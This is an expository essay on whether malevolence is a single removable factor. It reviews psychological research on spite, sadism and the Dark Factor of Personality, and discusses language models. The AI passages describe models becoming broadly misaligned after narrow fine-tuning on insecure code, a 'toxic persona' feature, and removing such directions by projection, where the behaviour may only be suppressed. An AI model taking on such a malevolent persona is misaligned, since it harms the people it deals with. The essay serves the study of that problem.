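# Is malevolence one removable factor? Evidence from human personality and language models

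## What would it mean for malevolence to be one removable factor?

Malevolence is a general name for the dispositions that lead people to harm or exploit others. Psychologists divide it into "dark traits": psychopathy (callousness and antisocial behaviour), narcissism (grandiosity), Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate), sadism, spitefulness and a few more. People who score high on one of these traits tend to score high on the others, and some psychologists explain this pattern by a single underlying "dark factor". A similar idea has come up in research on language models, the AI systems that produce text. After further training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, a model sometimes behaves badly in general. Researchers at OpenAI traced much of this change in one model to a single internal feature, which they called a "toxic persona".

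If malevolence is one factor, making a person or a machine less spiteful could also make them less sadistic, whereas several correlated traits would each need their own treatment. People use "one factor" for claims of very different strength, and it is easy to establish a weak claim and then act as if a stronger one were true.

### Spite and sadism

*The Psychology of Spite and the Measurement of Spitefulness* (Marcus, Zeigler-Hill and colleagues, 2014) includes a questionnaire in which every item describes harming someone else at some cost to oneself. In one item, a neighbour complains about loud music and the person playing it turns it up, knowing that a fine may follow. In another, the cost is only the time spent lingering in a parking space that another driver wants. The psychologists required this cost because it separates spite from ordinary selfishness, aggression and sadism. Lit Hub's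 *On Spite* also gives looser definitions, under which it is enough to risk harm to oneself or to gain nothing. Defining spite as harm done at a cost or without gain suits language models better, since a model seldom has anything of its own to lose.

Economists write spite as a formula:

u = own payoff − b × the other's payoff, with b above zero.

Here u is how much the agent values an outcome, and b is how much it minds the other party doing well. The formula is a simple case of the one in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments* (Levine, 1998), which multiplies the other player's payoff by a coefficient between −1 and 1. A player is altruistic if the coefficient is positive, selfish if it is zero, and spiteful if it is negative. The variable b is that coefficient with its sign flipped.

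A textbook case of spite is preferring $4 for oneself and $1 for the other player over $5 each. Under the formula, the first outcome is worth 4 − b and the second 5 − 5b, so a player prefers the spiteful choice when b exceeds one quarter. A much smaller b can be enough when the other player has more to lose. Marcus and colleagues describe an experiment by Pillutla and Murnighan in which one player offered another $2 out of $20. Players who refused got $1 and left the proposer with nothing. Refusing is better than accepting when 1 is greater than 2 − 18b, or when b exceeds about 0.06. Over a third of the players refused when they knew the size of the pot and believed that the proposer knew about their $1 fallback.

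Levine found that a fixed weight for each player did not fit data of this kind. If people were as spiteful as their refusals implied, they should have made far greedier offers than they did. He therefore let the weight depend on the opponent, so that players care less about the payoff of someone who seems spiteful and more about the payoff of someone who seems kind. So a person's b may be near zero with most people and rise sharply with someone who has treated them badly. This gives an intervention two separate things to change, the baseline and the reaction.

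Different motives can also produce the same weight. *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions* (Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis, 2003) puts a negative weight on a rival's surplus to explain why people overbid in laboratory auctions. In a second-price auction the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so a selfish bidder does best to bid what the object is worth to her. A spiteful bidder goes higher because, if she loses, her bid may set the price her rival pays. With two bidders, values spread evenly between 0 and 1, a rival who bids her true value, and b equal to 1, the spiteful bidder's best bid for something worth 0.5 to her is 0.75, so she will sometimes win at a loss. Morgan and colleagues point out that either envy or a calculated wish to weaken a competitor could lead to the same bids.

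Sadism is pleasure in another's suffering. For example, a man might read a colleague's clumsy email aloud at a staff lunch because he likes to watch her go red. He can be sadistic without giving anything up to hurt her and without caring whether she ends up better or worse off. Foulkes (2019), in *Sadism*, a review of the research, places the trait on a continuous scale from enjoying embarrassing others to enjoying torture. Some psychologists also count cruelty for the sake of power. Foulkes leaves it out, partly because every definition includes pleasure but only some include power, and partly because a person who seeks power over a victim may simply enjoy having it.

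A formula for sadism therefore needs a term for suffering itself:

u = own payoff + s × the other's suffering, with s above zero.

The spite term cannot replace a term for sadism, because lowering someone's payoff is different from making them suffer. A purely spiteful agent has a reason to secretly destroy money in a rival's forgotten account, which lowers the rival's payoff but causes no distress. A purely sadistic agent has a reason to tell a stranger that her son has died and take it back a minute later, which causes great distress but leaves her bank balance unchanged. Even if "payoff" were broadened to include suffering, a painless loss and a painful loss of equal size would count equally, and they do not count equally to a sadist.

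Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, ran an experiment close to the pure case. Students played a reaction game against an invented opponent, and whoever won a round could blast the loser with white noise. The opponent always chose a blast of zero, so the students had nothing to avenge. Some students could deliver their blast at once, while others first had to count letters in pages of nonsense text. Several dark traits predicted harsher blasts when students could deliver them at once, but only sadism predicted who would do the tedious counting for a chance to hurt someone. Only 71 students took part across both conditions, so the finding is suggestive at best.

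The students who counted letters were also spiteful in the narrow sense, since they accepted a boring task in order to do harm. One act can be both sadistic and spiteful, and a researcher who records only whether people give something up to harm others cannot tell which disposition produced it. To separate the two, she would have to vary how much the victim suffers while holding the victim's payoff fixed, and then vary the payoff while holding the suffering fixed. The same test works on a language model, and nobody has to settle whether the model feels pleasure, because s describes a preference and preferences show up in choices between outcomes.

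### Correlations, general factors and specific factors

A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together across a group. If the correlation between sadism and spite scores is 0, a straight-line fit does not help predict a person's spite score from their sadism score. If it is 1, the fit predicts the spite score exactly. A factor is an unobserved quantity that statisticians posit to account for the correlations among things they do observe. A trait's loading on a factor measures how strongly the two are related, on the same scale as a correlation.

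*Measuring the dark triad*, a 2025 study of two short questionnaires, describes a model that researchers often fit to dark traits. The model splits each answer into three uncorrelated parts. The general factor is what all the questions share. A specific factor is what the questions about one trait still share after accounting for the general factor, such as the grandiosity in narcissism or the impulsivity in psychopathy. The residual is what is unique to a single question.

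The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose sadism loads 0.8 on a common factor and spite loads 0.6, nothing else connects them, and the measurements are perfect. With every quantity on a scale that has an average of 0 and a variance of 1,

sadism = 0.8 × common factor + 0.6 × specific part of sadism

spite = 0.6 × common factor + 0.8 × specific part of spite

The two traits then correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The common factor accounts for 0.8² = 64% of the variance in sadism and 0.6² = 36% of the variance in spite. Among people with the same amount of the common factor, the traits are uncorrelated, but the specific parts still produce 36% of the original variance in sadism and 64% of that in spite. The standard deviations are 60% and 80% of their original size, so people with identical common-factor scores can still differ greatly in how spiteful they are.

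Inferring loadings from correlations is harder. The correlation of 0.48 between sadism and spite could also come from loadings of 0.96 and 0.5. A third trait lets us calculate the loadings. If psychopathy correlates at 0.72 with sadism and at 0.54 with spite (also invented numbers), the squared loading of sadism must be 0.48 × 0.72 / 0.54 = 0.64. But three correlations determine three loadings exactly, which leaves no data to test the one-factor model. Detecting a poor fit takes at least four traits.

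The 36% is the common factor's share of the variance in spite scores, not the amount of spite that would vanish along with the factor. *Bifactor Models for Predicting Criteria by General and Specific Factors* explains, for mental abilities, that a split of this kind concerns the differences that researchers observe between people. Suppose spite scores average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, and suppose the common factor really is a cause. Bringing everyone to the average level of the factor would shrink the standard deviation to 8 and leave the average at 50. Moving everyone down by two standard deviations of the factor would lower average spite by 0.6 × 2 × 10 = 12 points. Neither change would lower average spite by 36%. Conversely, a capacity that everyone has in equal measure, such as a basic grasp of what other people want, explains none of the differences in spite, but nobody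 could be spiteful without it.

### Directions inside a language model

A language model is a large network of simple arithmetic steps whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which are set during training. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights through a further, usually shorter, round of training on a smaller set of examples. While the model processes text, each layer of the network turns every word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers, called activations. Just as two numbers can locate a point on a sheet of paper, a list of several thousand numbers can locate a point in a space with several thousand dimensions.

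A direction is a line in a model's activation space along which some property of the output varies. To look for a hostility direction, researchers can average the activations behind hostile replies, average those behind harmless replies, and subtract one average from the other. They can then steer the model by adding some amount of the direction to its activations as it runs, or use projection to delete whatever amount is already present.

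In an invented two-dimensional example, the activations are (5, 0) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The amount of the direction present is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. Steering by 2 adds (1.2, 1.6), which gives (6.2, 1.6) and raises the amount to 5. Projection subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8), which gives (3.2, −2.4) and lowers the amount to 0. Most of the original vector remains, including anything about spite or sadism that lay along other directions. The weights don't change unless researchers build the edit into them.

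### Four claims

"Malevolence is one factor" can mean any of the following.

1. **Covariation.** The traits rise and fall together, across people or across models.
2. **Common cause.** One thing produces all of them.
3. **Shared representation.** One internal state or structure, in a brain or a network, carries all of them.
4. **Joint removal.** One intervention abolishes all of them.

Each of these can hold while the next one fails.

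Research on intelligence has long studied how traits can correlate without a common cause. Scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, and for a century the standard explanation was a single general ability. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas et al., 2017) describes an alternative in which each ability grows partly by itself and partly because the others have grown. A larger vocabulary helps with reasoning and better reasoning helps with vocabulary, so the two become correlated with no common source. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit et al., 2017) tested this on 785 people aged 14 to 25, most of whom took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those with better reasoning gained more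 in vocabulary. A model with this mutual help described the changes better than one with a single general ability.

*Common Cause Versus Dynamic Mutualism* (Aristodemou, Kievit and colleagues, 2023) made the same comparison for the general factor of mental disorder in 1,482 adolescents, and mutual influence again explained change over time better than a common cause did. Dark traits might work this way too. Someone who enjoys humiliating people makes enemies, and someone with enemies has more occasions to take revenge at some loss to themselves. Even if a general-factor model fit the data well, that would not rule out mutual influence. Van Bork and colleagues, quoted in *Investigating the Dimensionality of Early Numeracy*, argue that any set of measures with only positive correlations will support such a model, whether or not a general factor lies behind them.

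A common cause need not leave a shared representation either. A brutal childhood could teach a person to repay every slight and, through a separate process, to enjoy other people's fear. In a language model, the cause is often known because a developer ran one round of fine-tuning on one dataset. That fine-tuning could still shift two separate directions, one that contributes to vindictive advice and another that contributes to cruel jokes. The two behaviours would appear together, but deleting either direction would leave the other behaviour intact.

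Removing spite and sadism together can fail even if they share a representation. Spiteful replies might also depend on a separate direction, so projecting out the shared one would only weaken them. Later layers might reconstruct what projection removed from an earlier layer. The behaviour might also stop but return after a little more training. In that case the disposition was suppressed, meaning that it no longer showed, but not removed, because something remained that could bring it back.

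Joint removal can also succeed for reasons that have nothing to do with a common factor. A model so badly damaged that it produces only gibberish is neither spiteful nor sadistic, and neither is a person under general anaesthetic. Anyone who claims to have removed malevolence specifically therefore has to show that the model's other abilities remain, for example that it can still answer ordinary questions and recognise a cruel message for a moderator.

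## What is the dark factor of personality, and what supports it?

In *The Dark Core of Personality* (2018), the psychologists Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler proposed that one disposition, which they called the Dark Factor of Personality, or D, underlies every dark trait. They modeled the idea on the general factor of intelligence, which Charles Spearman had proposed about a century earlier. *Psychologists define 'the dark core of personality'*, a plain-language account from Zettler's university, the University of Copenhagen, makes the same comparison.

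### The definition

The dark factor of personality (D) is the tendency to pursue one's own utility while disregarding, accepting or malevolently provoking harm to others, along with beliefs that justify doing so.

"Utility" includes money, status, pleasure and the feeling of being superior to someone. Spite therefore fits the definition, since the man who risks a fine to annoy his neighbour with loud music gets satisfaction from it. Harm includes any material, emotional or physical damage to another person.

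Nearly everything people choose gives them some satisfaction, so D differs from ordinary motivation mostly in the harm it does to others. Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig applied this test when they later built a questionnaire for D, described in *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality* (2019). They dropped self-interest, one of the nine traits in the original studies, because wanting money, recognition or success rarely harms other people.

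Disregarding, accepting and provoking harm are different attitudes. A person who disregards harm hardly notices it, while one who accepts it notices but doesn't care. Both give the other person's payoff a weight of zero, so they would usually make the same choices. A person who malevolently provokes harm benefits from the harm itself, which corresponds to a positive b (spite) or a positive s (sadism) in the formulas above. Moshagen and colleagues associate disregard mainly with psychopathy, acceptance with Machiavellianism, and provocation with sadism.

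D covers ruthless selfishness as well as malice. An executive who keeps selling a faulty heater because a recall would cost him his bonus could be high in D without wishing his customers harm. If someone's D score falls, they may only have become less willing to hurt people for gain, while remaining just as spiteful or sadistic.

The last part of the definition is that people high in D hold beliefs that make the harm acceptable to them, for example that they deserve more than others, that life is a ruthless competition, or that stupid people deserve to be exploited. According to the University of Copenhagen account, such beliefs also keep guilt and shame away. No particular belief is required, so two landlords who cheat their tenants out of a deposit could be equally high in D even if one thinks that all tenants are liars and the other thinks that everyone in business cheats.

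The theory treats each dark trait as a "flavoured" manifestation of D. A trait can involve more of one part of the definition, as sadism does with provoking harm, or it can include something unrelated to D. For example, narcissism often comes with a confident, outgoing manner, and psychopathy with poor impulse control, neither of which is malevolent in itself. Moshagen and colleagues also hold that the malevolent part of any dark trait is due to D. If they are right, the malice in spite and sadism has the same source, and a treatment that removed D would remove it from both.

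### The first studies and the bifactor model

The original studies measured nine traits: egoism, Machiavellianism, moral disengagement, narcissism, psychological entitlement, psychopathy, sadism, self-interest and spitefulness. Moral disengagement is a way of thinking that lets people behave unethically without feeling bad, and psychological entitlement is a lasting belief that one deserves better treatment than others. More than 2,500 people, recruited through German online panels, took part in three online surveys of about 25 minutes each. They rated how much they agreed with a series of statements, for example that people who never cut corners will struggle to succeed.

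There were 93 statements from nine existing questionnaires. The psychologists analysed the answers with a bifactor model, the kind of model described earlier that splits each answer into a general factor, a specific factor and a residual. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a statement about sadism loads 0.6 on D and 0.3 on a factor specific to sadism:

answer = 0.6 × D + 0.3 × specific part of sadism + residual

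Two sadism statements with these loadings correlate at 0.6² + 0.3² = 0.45. If a spite statement also loads 0.6 on D, it correlates with each of them at only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, because they share only D. In the model, D accounts for all correlations between statements about different traits, and the specific factors account for any extra correlation among statements about the same trait. To fit the model, a computer starts with a guess for every loading, calculates the correlations those loadings imply, and adjusts the loadings until the implied correlations match the data as closely as possible.

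Researchers then calculate D's share of the common variance, which excludes the residual. For the sadism statement, the common variance is 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45, so D's share is 0.36 / 0.45 = 80%.

The original studies found a single general factor, but their questionnaires were not ideal. About a quarter of the 93 statements loaded only weakly on D. Agreeing with a statement raised a person's score for 83 of them and lowered it for only ten. People who tend to agree with whatever they read would therefore look egoistic, sadistic and spiteful all at once, and enough of them could inflate a general factor or even produce one.

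In 2019, Moshagen and colleagues rewrote about a third of a new pool of statements so that agreement and disagreement counted equally often as dark, to check that the general factor wasn't just a product of people who agree with everything. They fitted a bifactor model to 118 statements on 12 traits, using answers from 77,218 people. Every statement still loaded on D, with loadings from 0.34 to 0.73 and an average of 0.52, so agreeing with everything does not fully explain the factor. The correlations the model implied typically differed from those in the data by 0.04, which is a good fit. D explained 78% of the common variance overall, 92% for psychopathy, and 90% for both Machiavellianism and "Frustralia", a bitter kind of amorality that comes from frustration.

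The 78% doesn't mean that D explains 78% of the differences in people's answers. In a simpler analysis of the same 118 statements, the first factor explained 30% of all the variance, and each of 11 smaller factors explained between 1% and 3%. Most of the variance in answers to any one statement is specific to that statement or is noise. Much of this cancels out when researchers add up dozens of answers, so D scores can be precise even though D poorly predicts how someone will answer a single statement.

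The results describe differences between people. Those who agree more than others with sadistic statements also tend to agree more with spiteful ones, and one general factor, D, summarises this pattern compactly. Whether D also causes the pattern is a separate question. Moshagen and colleagues lean towards thinking it does, citing a follow-up in which people's D scores predicted their dark traits four years later, often about as well as earlier scores on those traits did. Changes in D over that time also accompanied changes in the traits. But the traits were again self-reported, and we would also expect a good summary of several traits to predict them and to change when they change.

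### How researchers measure D now

Until 2019, measuring D meant giving people long questionnaires for many separate traits. Moshagen and colleagues looked for a shorter set of statements, starting with 184 statements from established questionnaires for 12 traits. Eight of the traits came from the original studies, and the other four were greed, self-centredness, Frustralia and Crudelia, a brutal kind of amorality.

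Most participants were volunteers whom news coverage of D had led to a website where they could find out their own score. In the three rounds used to choose the statements, each person rated 30, 60 or 80 drawn at random from the pool, and the psychologists calculated the correlation between any two statements from the people who had rated both. In the last of these rounds, an average of more than 21,000 people rated each pair. The three rounds and four smaller samples used to check the results included over 165,000 people in total.

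The psychologists first removed statements that correlated weakly with the total score or closely duplicated others, eventually leaving the 118. Testing every possible subset would have taken far too long, so they used a genetic algorithm, which scores many candidate sets, keeps the best, mixes them with one another, randomly swaps a few statements in and out, and repeats. A set scored well if its total tracked the total for all 118, its statements loaded strongly on one factor, and it contained statements from many different traits, about half of them reversed. Sets also scored better if their statements behaved similarly across sexes, age groups and countries.

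The result was a set of 70 statements, the D70, and shorter versions with 35 and 16 (the D35 and D16). D70 scores are very stable, with a correlation of 0.95 when 77 people filled in the questionnaire twice, about five weeks apart. The shorter versions correlate with the D70 at 0.98 and 0.95, but these figures are inflated because the psychologists calculated the short scores from the same answers as the long ones.

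D explained 85% of the common variance in the D70, up from 78% in the set of 118 statements. For six of the 12 traits, including spitefulness, D left no shared variance for a specific factor to explain, but sadism kept a specific factor. The result for spitefulness doesn't show that spite is nothing but D, because the psychologists picked the D70's statements for being good indicators of D and so had already discarded much of what might have been specific to spite. They point this out and advise against using the D70 to measure individual traits. The same caution applies more mildly to the 78%, since statements that loaded weakly on D had also been removed before the set of 118 was final.

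The participants came from more than 150 countries, including over 3,000 from Thailand and over 2,000 each from Brazil and India. But everyone answered in English, and the psychologists did not formally test whether the statements measure the same thing in every country. The sample shows that the questionnaire works for international, English-speaking volunteers, many of them curious about their own dark side, but it does not support comparisons of how malevolent different nations are.

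Translation can change what a statement measures, because what counts as dark is partly cultural. Wang, Zhang and Xin (2022), in *Item Response Theory Analysis of the Dark Factor of Personality Scale*, adapted the D35 for Chinese students. Before the main survey they dropped three statements, including "For most things, there is a point of having enough." People who disagree with it are supposed to be greedy, and therefore darker. Wang and colleagues objected that greed is not always bad in a Chinese context, where a person can be greedy for knowledge, and that Chinese culture does not treat it as a grave sin. After 762 students had answered the other 32 statements, the researchers removed four more that worked badly. The remaining 28 measured D precisely at various levels, so a similar scale seems to work in Chinese, at least among students.

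### Does it matter which traits go in?

If D is common to all dark traits, it shouldn't matter much which ones researchers use to measure it. Horsten, Moshagen and Hilbig (2023) tested this in *On the (number of) aversive traits it takes to approximate the common*. Their 1,676 German participants, aged 18 to 69, answered questionnaires on 16 traits over several sessions. The researchers fitted a bifactor model to all 16 traits to give each participant a D score. They then did the same for each of the 63,002 possible combinations of two to eleven traits and checked how closely the new scores matched those based on all 16.

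| Traits combined | Number of combinations | Correlation with full D, lowest 1% of combinations | Correlation with full D, lowest 10% of combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 0.52 or less | 0.60 or less |
| 3 | 560 | 0.63 or less | 0.79 or less |
| 4 | 1,820 | 0.72 or less | 0.86 or less |
| 5 | 4,368 | 0.86 or less | 0.90 or less |
| 6 | 8,008 | 0.90 or less | 0.93 or less |

The choice of traits matters a lot when D is estimated from only two or three, but hardly at all with six or more. The popular "Dark Triad" of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism correlated at 0.85 with full D, as did the "Dark Tetrad", which adds sadism. Both were below the median for combinations of their size, which was 0.86 for three traits and 0.90 for four. The combination of frustralia, self-centredness and selfishness correlated at 0.94.

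One reason for the poor showing is that the narcissism scale mostly measures self-admiration, which need not hurt anyone. Another is that sadism had the lowest average score of all the traits, 1.44 on a scale from 1 to 5, probably because few people will agree with a statement like "Hurting people would be exciting." When nearly everyone scores near the bottom of a scale, the scale can't distinguish between them, and its correlations with other measures shrink. A weak correlation between sadism and D on a questionnaire may therefore be due more to the questionnaire than to sadism itself.

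A researcher who wants to know what is specific to spite has to subtract what it shares with other dark traits. The study's practical lesson is that if she has measured only two or three of them, she will probably subtract the wrong amount. The study is weaker as evidence for D itself, because each partial score used some of the same answers, from the same people, as the full score. When 16 traits are all positively correlated, a general factor from any six will resemble a general factor from all 16, whatever produced the correlations.

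### D and behaviour

Most of the evidence for D comes from self-reports. Among 498 people who completed the D70 and then other questionnaires ten days later, D correlated at about 0.92 with seeing the world as a competitive jungle, at about 0.66 with aggression, and at 0.32 to 0.37 with a list of past crimes and misdeeds, depending on the version of the D questionnaire. The first correlation is so high that the jungle worldview is almost the same measurement as D. This fits a definition of D that includes justifying beliefs, but it makes the worldview hardly independent evidence for D.

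The same people then had a chance to cheat to get out of three tedious letter-counting tasks. They could skip the tasks if they tossed a coin twice and reported two heads. Nobody could check the result, and the pay was the same either way. An honest person gets two heads a quarter of the time, so the researchers could estimate the amount of cheating without knowing who had cheated. For example, if 40% of a group reported two heads, the share of cheats would be (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 20%. After a correction for people who really did toss two heads, D correlated at 0.34 with cheating.

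In another sample, 537 people made six decisions about how to divide points, worth £4 per hundred, between themselves and a stranger. People higher in D kept more for themselves, with a correlation of −0.43 between D and generosity. Someone one standard deviation above average on D would be expected to be 0.43 standard deviations below average in generosity. This is a substantial link for personality research, but many people are much more or less generous than their D scores would predict.

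In the original studies and the four-year follow-up, the specific parts of the dark traits rarely added much to D's predictions, particularly for behaviour. This is probably the best evidence that the dark traits predict behaviour mainly through what they share. One exception, mentioned by Moshagen and colleagues, is an experiment by Jones and Paulhus in which all three Dark Triad traits predicted cheating when the risk of being caught was low, but only psychopathy did when punishment was likely. A plausible reason is poor impulse control, which according to the theory lies mostly outside D.

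Zettler has suggested that a person's D score could help to assess whether they will reoffend. The studies above are weak evidence for this because they involved online volunteers and paid panels rather than offenders, and they counted only self-reported crimes.

In the behavioural test closest to malice, the same 537 people made nine further decisions in which they could give up some of their own money to leave the stranger with even less. An invented example is a choice between 80 points each and a split of 70 for oneself and 20 for the stranger. Under the formula for spite, the second option is better when 70 − 20b exceeds 80 − 80b, which happens when b is greater than one sixth. D correlated at 0.22 with choosing to harm the stranger, the weakest of the three behavioural results.

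Moshagen and colleagues call this a measure of sadism, but by the definitions used here it measures spite. It records what people will pay to lower a stranger's payoff, without varying how much the stranger suffers. The stranger hasn't provoked them, so the game can detect only baseline spite, not spite in response to mistreatment.

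## Is the dark factor a cause of dark traits or a summary of them?

Moshagen and colleagues treat the dark factor (D) as a cause of the dark traits, but most of the evidence shows only that it summarises them well. A price index summarises thousands of prices, but changing the index doesn't make bread cheaper. If D is a summary of this kind, it is not a single thing in a person that a treatment could remove.

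Critics have explained the correlations in other ways. D may be an older personality trait under a new name, it may be an artifact of the statistical model, or the traits may reinforce one another.

### An older trait under a new name

Before D, psychologists looked for the core of the dark traits in two general models of personality. Both models come from grouping everyday adjectives that tend to describe the same people. The Five-Factor Model includes Agreeableness, which runs from kindness and warmth down to coldness, selfishness and slyness. The HEXACO model has six dimensions, including Honesty-Humility. People who score low on Honesty-Humility flatter others to get favours, feel entitled to privileges, and would cheat if they stood to gain.

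The jangle fallacy is treating two things as different only because they have different names. Horsten (2023), in the doctoral thesis *Manoeuvering through the jangle jungle*, brings together several tests of whether D is an example of it. In one, D correlated at −0.64 with Agreeableness. D overlaps more with low Honesty-Humility. In four studies with over 2,500 people, Horsten, Moshagen and colleagues (2021), in *Theoretical and empirical dissociations between the Dark Factor of Personality*, found that D and low Honesty-Humility shared about 66% of their variance, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.81.

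Vize and Lynam objected that the test of Agreeableness had used too narrow a measure, with too few questions about modesty and sincerity. They recommended a broader one that combines Agreeableness questions with questions from the HEXACO scales. Using this approach, Vize and colleagues found a 90% overlap with D, while Horsten's group found 34% using a blend that she calls AG+. These figures correspond to correlations of about 0.95 and 0.58, although the two comparisons are supposed to be the same. The lower figure is odd because AG+ contains Honesty-Humility questions, and Honesty-Humility alone shares two thirds of its variance with D. Horsten concludes that AG+ is a worse stand-in for D than either of its components. Alternatively, the overlap may depend heavily on the questions and the sample, in which case neither percentage is strong evidence.

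Horsten's main argument doesn't depend on the size of the overlap. If D and low Honesty-Humility were the same thing, then once researchers knew a person's score on one, the other would not help them predict anything else. The 2021 paper tested this on a German panel in which 1,261 people answered questionnaires on Honesty-Humility and nine dark traits in 2014, and 470 of them answered the dark-trait questionnaires again in 2018. To predict spitefulness in 2018, the psychologists calculated D from the other eight traits, so that spite questions were not predicting spite questions. D in 2014 correlated at 0.66 with spitefulness in 2018. Low Honesty-Humility correlated with it at 0.48, and D and low Honesty-Humility correlated at 0.80 with each other. The share of variance that two predictors explain together is

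R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2 × r₁ × r₂ × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with the outcome and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. Here this gives (0.436 + 0.230 − 0.507) / 0.36, or about 44%. Low Honesty-Humility explains 0.48² = 23% by itself, so D adds roughly 20 percentage points. D explains 44% by itself, so low Honesty-Humility adds almost nothing. For sadism, where the correlations were 0.53 and 0.45, D adds only about 8 points. Across all nine traits, according to Horsten, D added between 8 and 20 points. Low Honesty-Humility added something of its own for narcissism, entitlement and self-interest.

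The other studies found more differences of this kind. Callousness correlated at 0.86 with D and 0.54 with low Honesty-Humility, while the wish to impress people correlated at 0.58 with D and 0.74 with low Honesty-Humility. Agreeableness predicted concern for others far better than D did, but D better predicted most of the other outcomes in that comparison.

These results make it hard to maintain that the questionnaires are interchangeable, but they are weaker evidence about causes. The D questionnaires include statements about callousness and beliefs that excuse harm, so it is not very surprising that D predicts callousness and distrust better than a scale without such statements. However, leaving out the one D statement about trust made little difference to the result for distrust. Horsten acknowledges that there is no agreed cut-off for when two overlapping traits count as one. The critics'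 proposed alternatives to D are also summaries of adjectives that tend to describe the same people, so renaming D after one of them would not settle whether anything causes the pattern.

Spite should be the clearest difference between D and low Honesty-Humility. For someone low in Honesty-Humility, harm to others is a by-product of getting money or status, whereas D includes harming people at one's own expense. Horsten and colleagues therefore expected D to better predict choices in the game where people can pay to leave a stranger with less. It did not do so among the 313 people tested. The corrected results in Horsten's thesis show that only low Honesty-Humility added to what the other predicted. The researchers suggest that participants got little out of harming a stranger whose suffering they couldn't see. That could explain why sadists held back, but a spiteful person, as defined here,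 only needs the stranger to end up with less. So the claim that D captures spite better than Honesty-Humility does rests on self-reports.

The dispute continues. Navas, Fernández-del-Río and Ramos-Villagrasa (2026), in *Using a serious game for a brief assessment of dark personality*, still list low Honesty-Humility and low Agreeableness as alternatives to D.

### A product of the bifactor model

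The main statistical evidence for D is that bifactor models fit the data well, but they can fit well even when no general factor exists.

*Measuring the dark triad* pooled 13 North American samples, with 13,467 people in total, who had filled in the Short Dark Triad, a questionnaire with nine questions each on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. One of the study's models has no general factor, only three separate traits that correlate for unspecified reasons. In that model, Machiavellianism and psychopathy correlated at 0.92, Machiavellianism and narcissism at 0.72, and narcissism and psychopathy at 0.73.

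Suppose this model is completely true. A bifactor model can still reproduce all three correlations exactly, with a general factor that accounts for 0.92 × 0.73 / 0.72 = 93% of the variance in psychopathy, 91% in Machiavellianism and 57% in narcissism. A question that loads 0.70 on psychopathy in the first model then loads 0.68 on the general factor and 0.18 on a factor specific to psychopathy. The same calculation works for any three positive correlations, as long as none of the percentages exceeds 100. The bifactor model therefore fits at least as well as the model with no general factor. It usually fits better, because it has 24 more adjustable numbers for this questionnaire, which can fit accidental correlations, such as one between two similar questions that belong to different traits. The usual statistical penalties for complexity count the extra numbers but don't measure how many different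 patterns they allow a model to fit.

Researchers have often cited this better fit as evidence for a dark core. The 2025 study confirmed it and then examined what the general factor consisted of. In the Short Dark Triad, the item most strongly related to the general factor was "People who mess with me always regret it." It loaded 0.76 on the general factor and only 0.08 on the specific factor for psychopathy, the trait it is supposed to measure. In the Dirty Dozen, a rival 12-item questionnaire, the item was "I tend to exploit others for my own ends", which loaded 0.89 on the general factor and −0.06 on the specific factor for Machiavellianism.

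The researchers then fitted a model that defines the general factor as whatever the other questions share with that one question. The loadings hardly changed. This was the only model that fitted the Dirty Dozen well (2,727 people in six samples), and no model fitted the Short Dark Triad adequately. The researchers concluded that the general factor in such data is very likely a "reference factor", which takes its meaning from whichever question or trait dominates the sample. They advised against using the ordinary bifactor model for the dark triad.

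The matching loadings are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers used the bifactor results to pick the reference question for the Short Dark Triad. The difference between the two questionnaires is more informative. Both are meant to measure the same three traits, but the general factor is closest to revenge in one and to exploitation in the other. Treatments for vengefulness and exploitativeness might have little in common. The study also dropped three of 16 samples for the longer questionnaire and five of 11 for the shorter one because their correlations differed too much from the rest, so the general factor may vary more between groups than the pooled figures suggest.

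This criticism is strongest against studies that extract a dark core from two or three short scales. Studies of D usually measure nine or more traits. Nine traits have 36 correlations with one another, and a single general factor has to account for all of them with nine loadings, so the model could have failed to fit. The 2025 study also objects that a bifactor model treats traits as interchangeable samples from a larger set, as if a researcher measured someone's narcissism in a random selection of social situations, whereas psychologists chose the dark triad traits deliberately, for their differences as well as their overlap. D theory, though, treats dark traits as roughly interchangeable, and the finding that any six or more of them give nearly the same D score fits that claim.

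A good fit across many traits still wouldn't establish a cause because, as van Bork and colleagues explain, positive correlations of any origin will support a general factor. But the 2025 study doesn't rule out a common cause. It recommends choosing a candidate in advance, such as callousness or low Agreeableness, measuring it directly, and then checking how much of each dark trait it explains.

### A network of traits

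In a network model, the traits have no hidden source. Each trait is a point, and a line joins two of them if they still correlate after the statistician has taken all the others into account. Take the invented figures used earlier, in which sadism correlated at 0.48 with spite and at 0.72 with psychopathy, and spite correlated at 0.54 with psychopathy. The correlation between sadism and spite among people with the same level of psychopathy is

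(0.48 − 0.72 × 0.54) / √((1 − 0.72²) × (1 − 0.54²)) = 0.16

so the network would have a weak line between them. If sadism and spite had correlated at 0.39, which is 0.72 × 0.54, the answer would have been zero. They would then be connected only through psychopathy, and a network researcher might suspect that psychopathy holds the group together.

The figures that gave 0.16 came from a model with a single common factor. A common factor leaves weak lines between every pair of traits in the network, because no single trait measures it perfectly. A dense network is therefore poor evidence against a common cause, and missing lines are more informative than present ones.

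In *Structure of Darkness*, Gojković, Dostanić and Đurić (2022) applied network analysis to the Short Dark Triad together with a questionnaire on two sides of narcissism (seeking admiration and putting down rivals) and one on empathy. The empathy questionnaire separates knowing what other people feel from sharing it. It also measures affective dissonance, which means feeling the opposite of what another person feels, such as pleasure at their distress.

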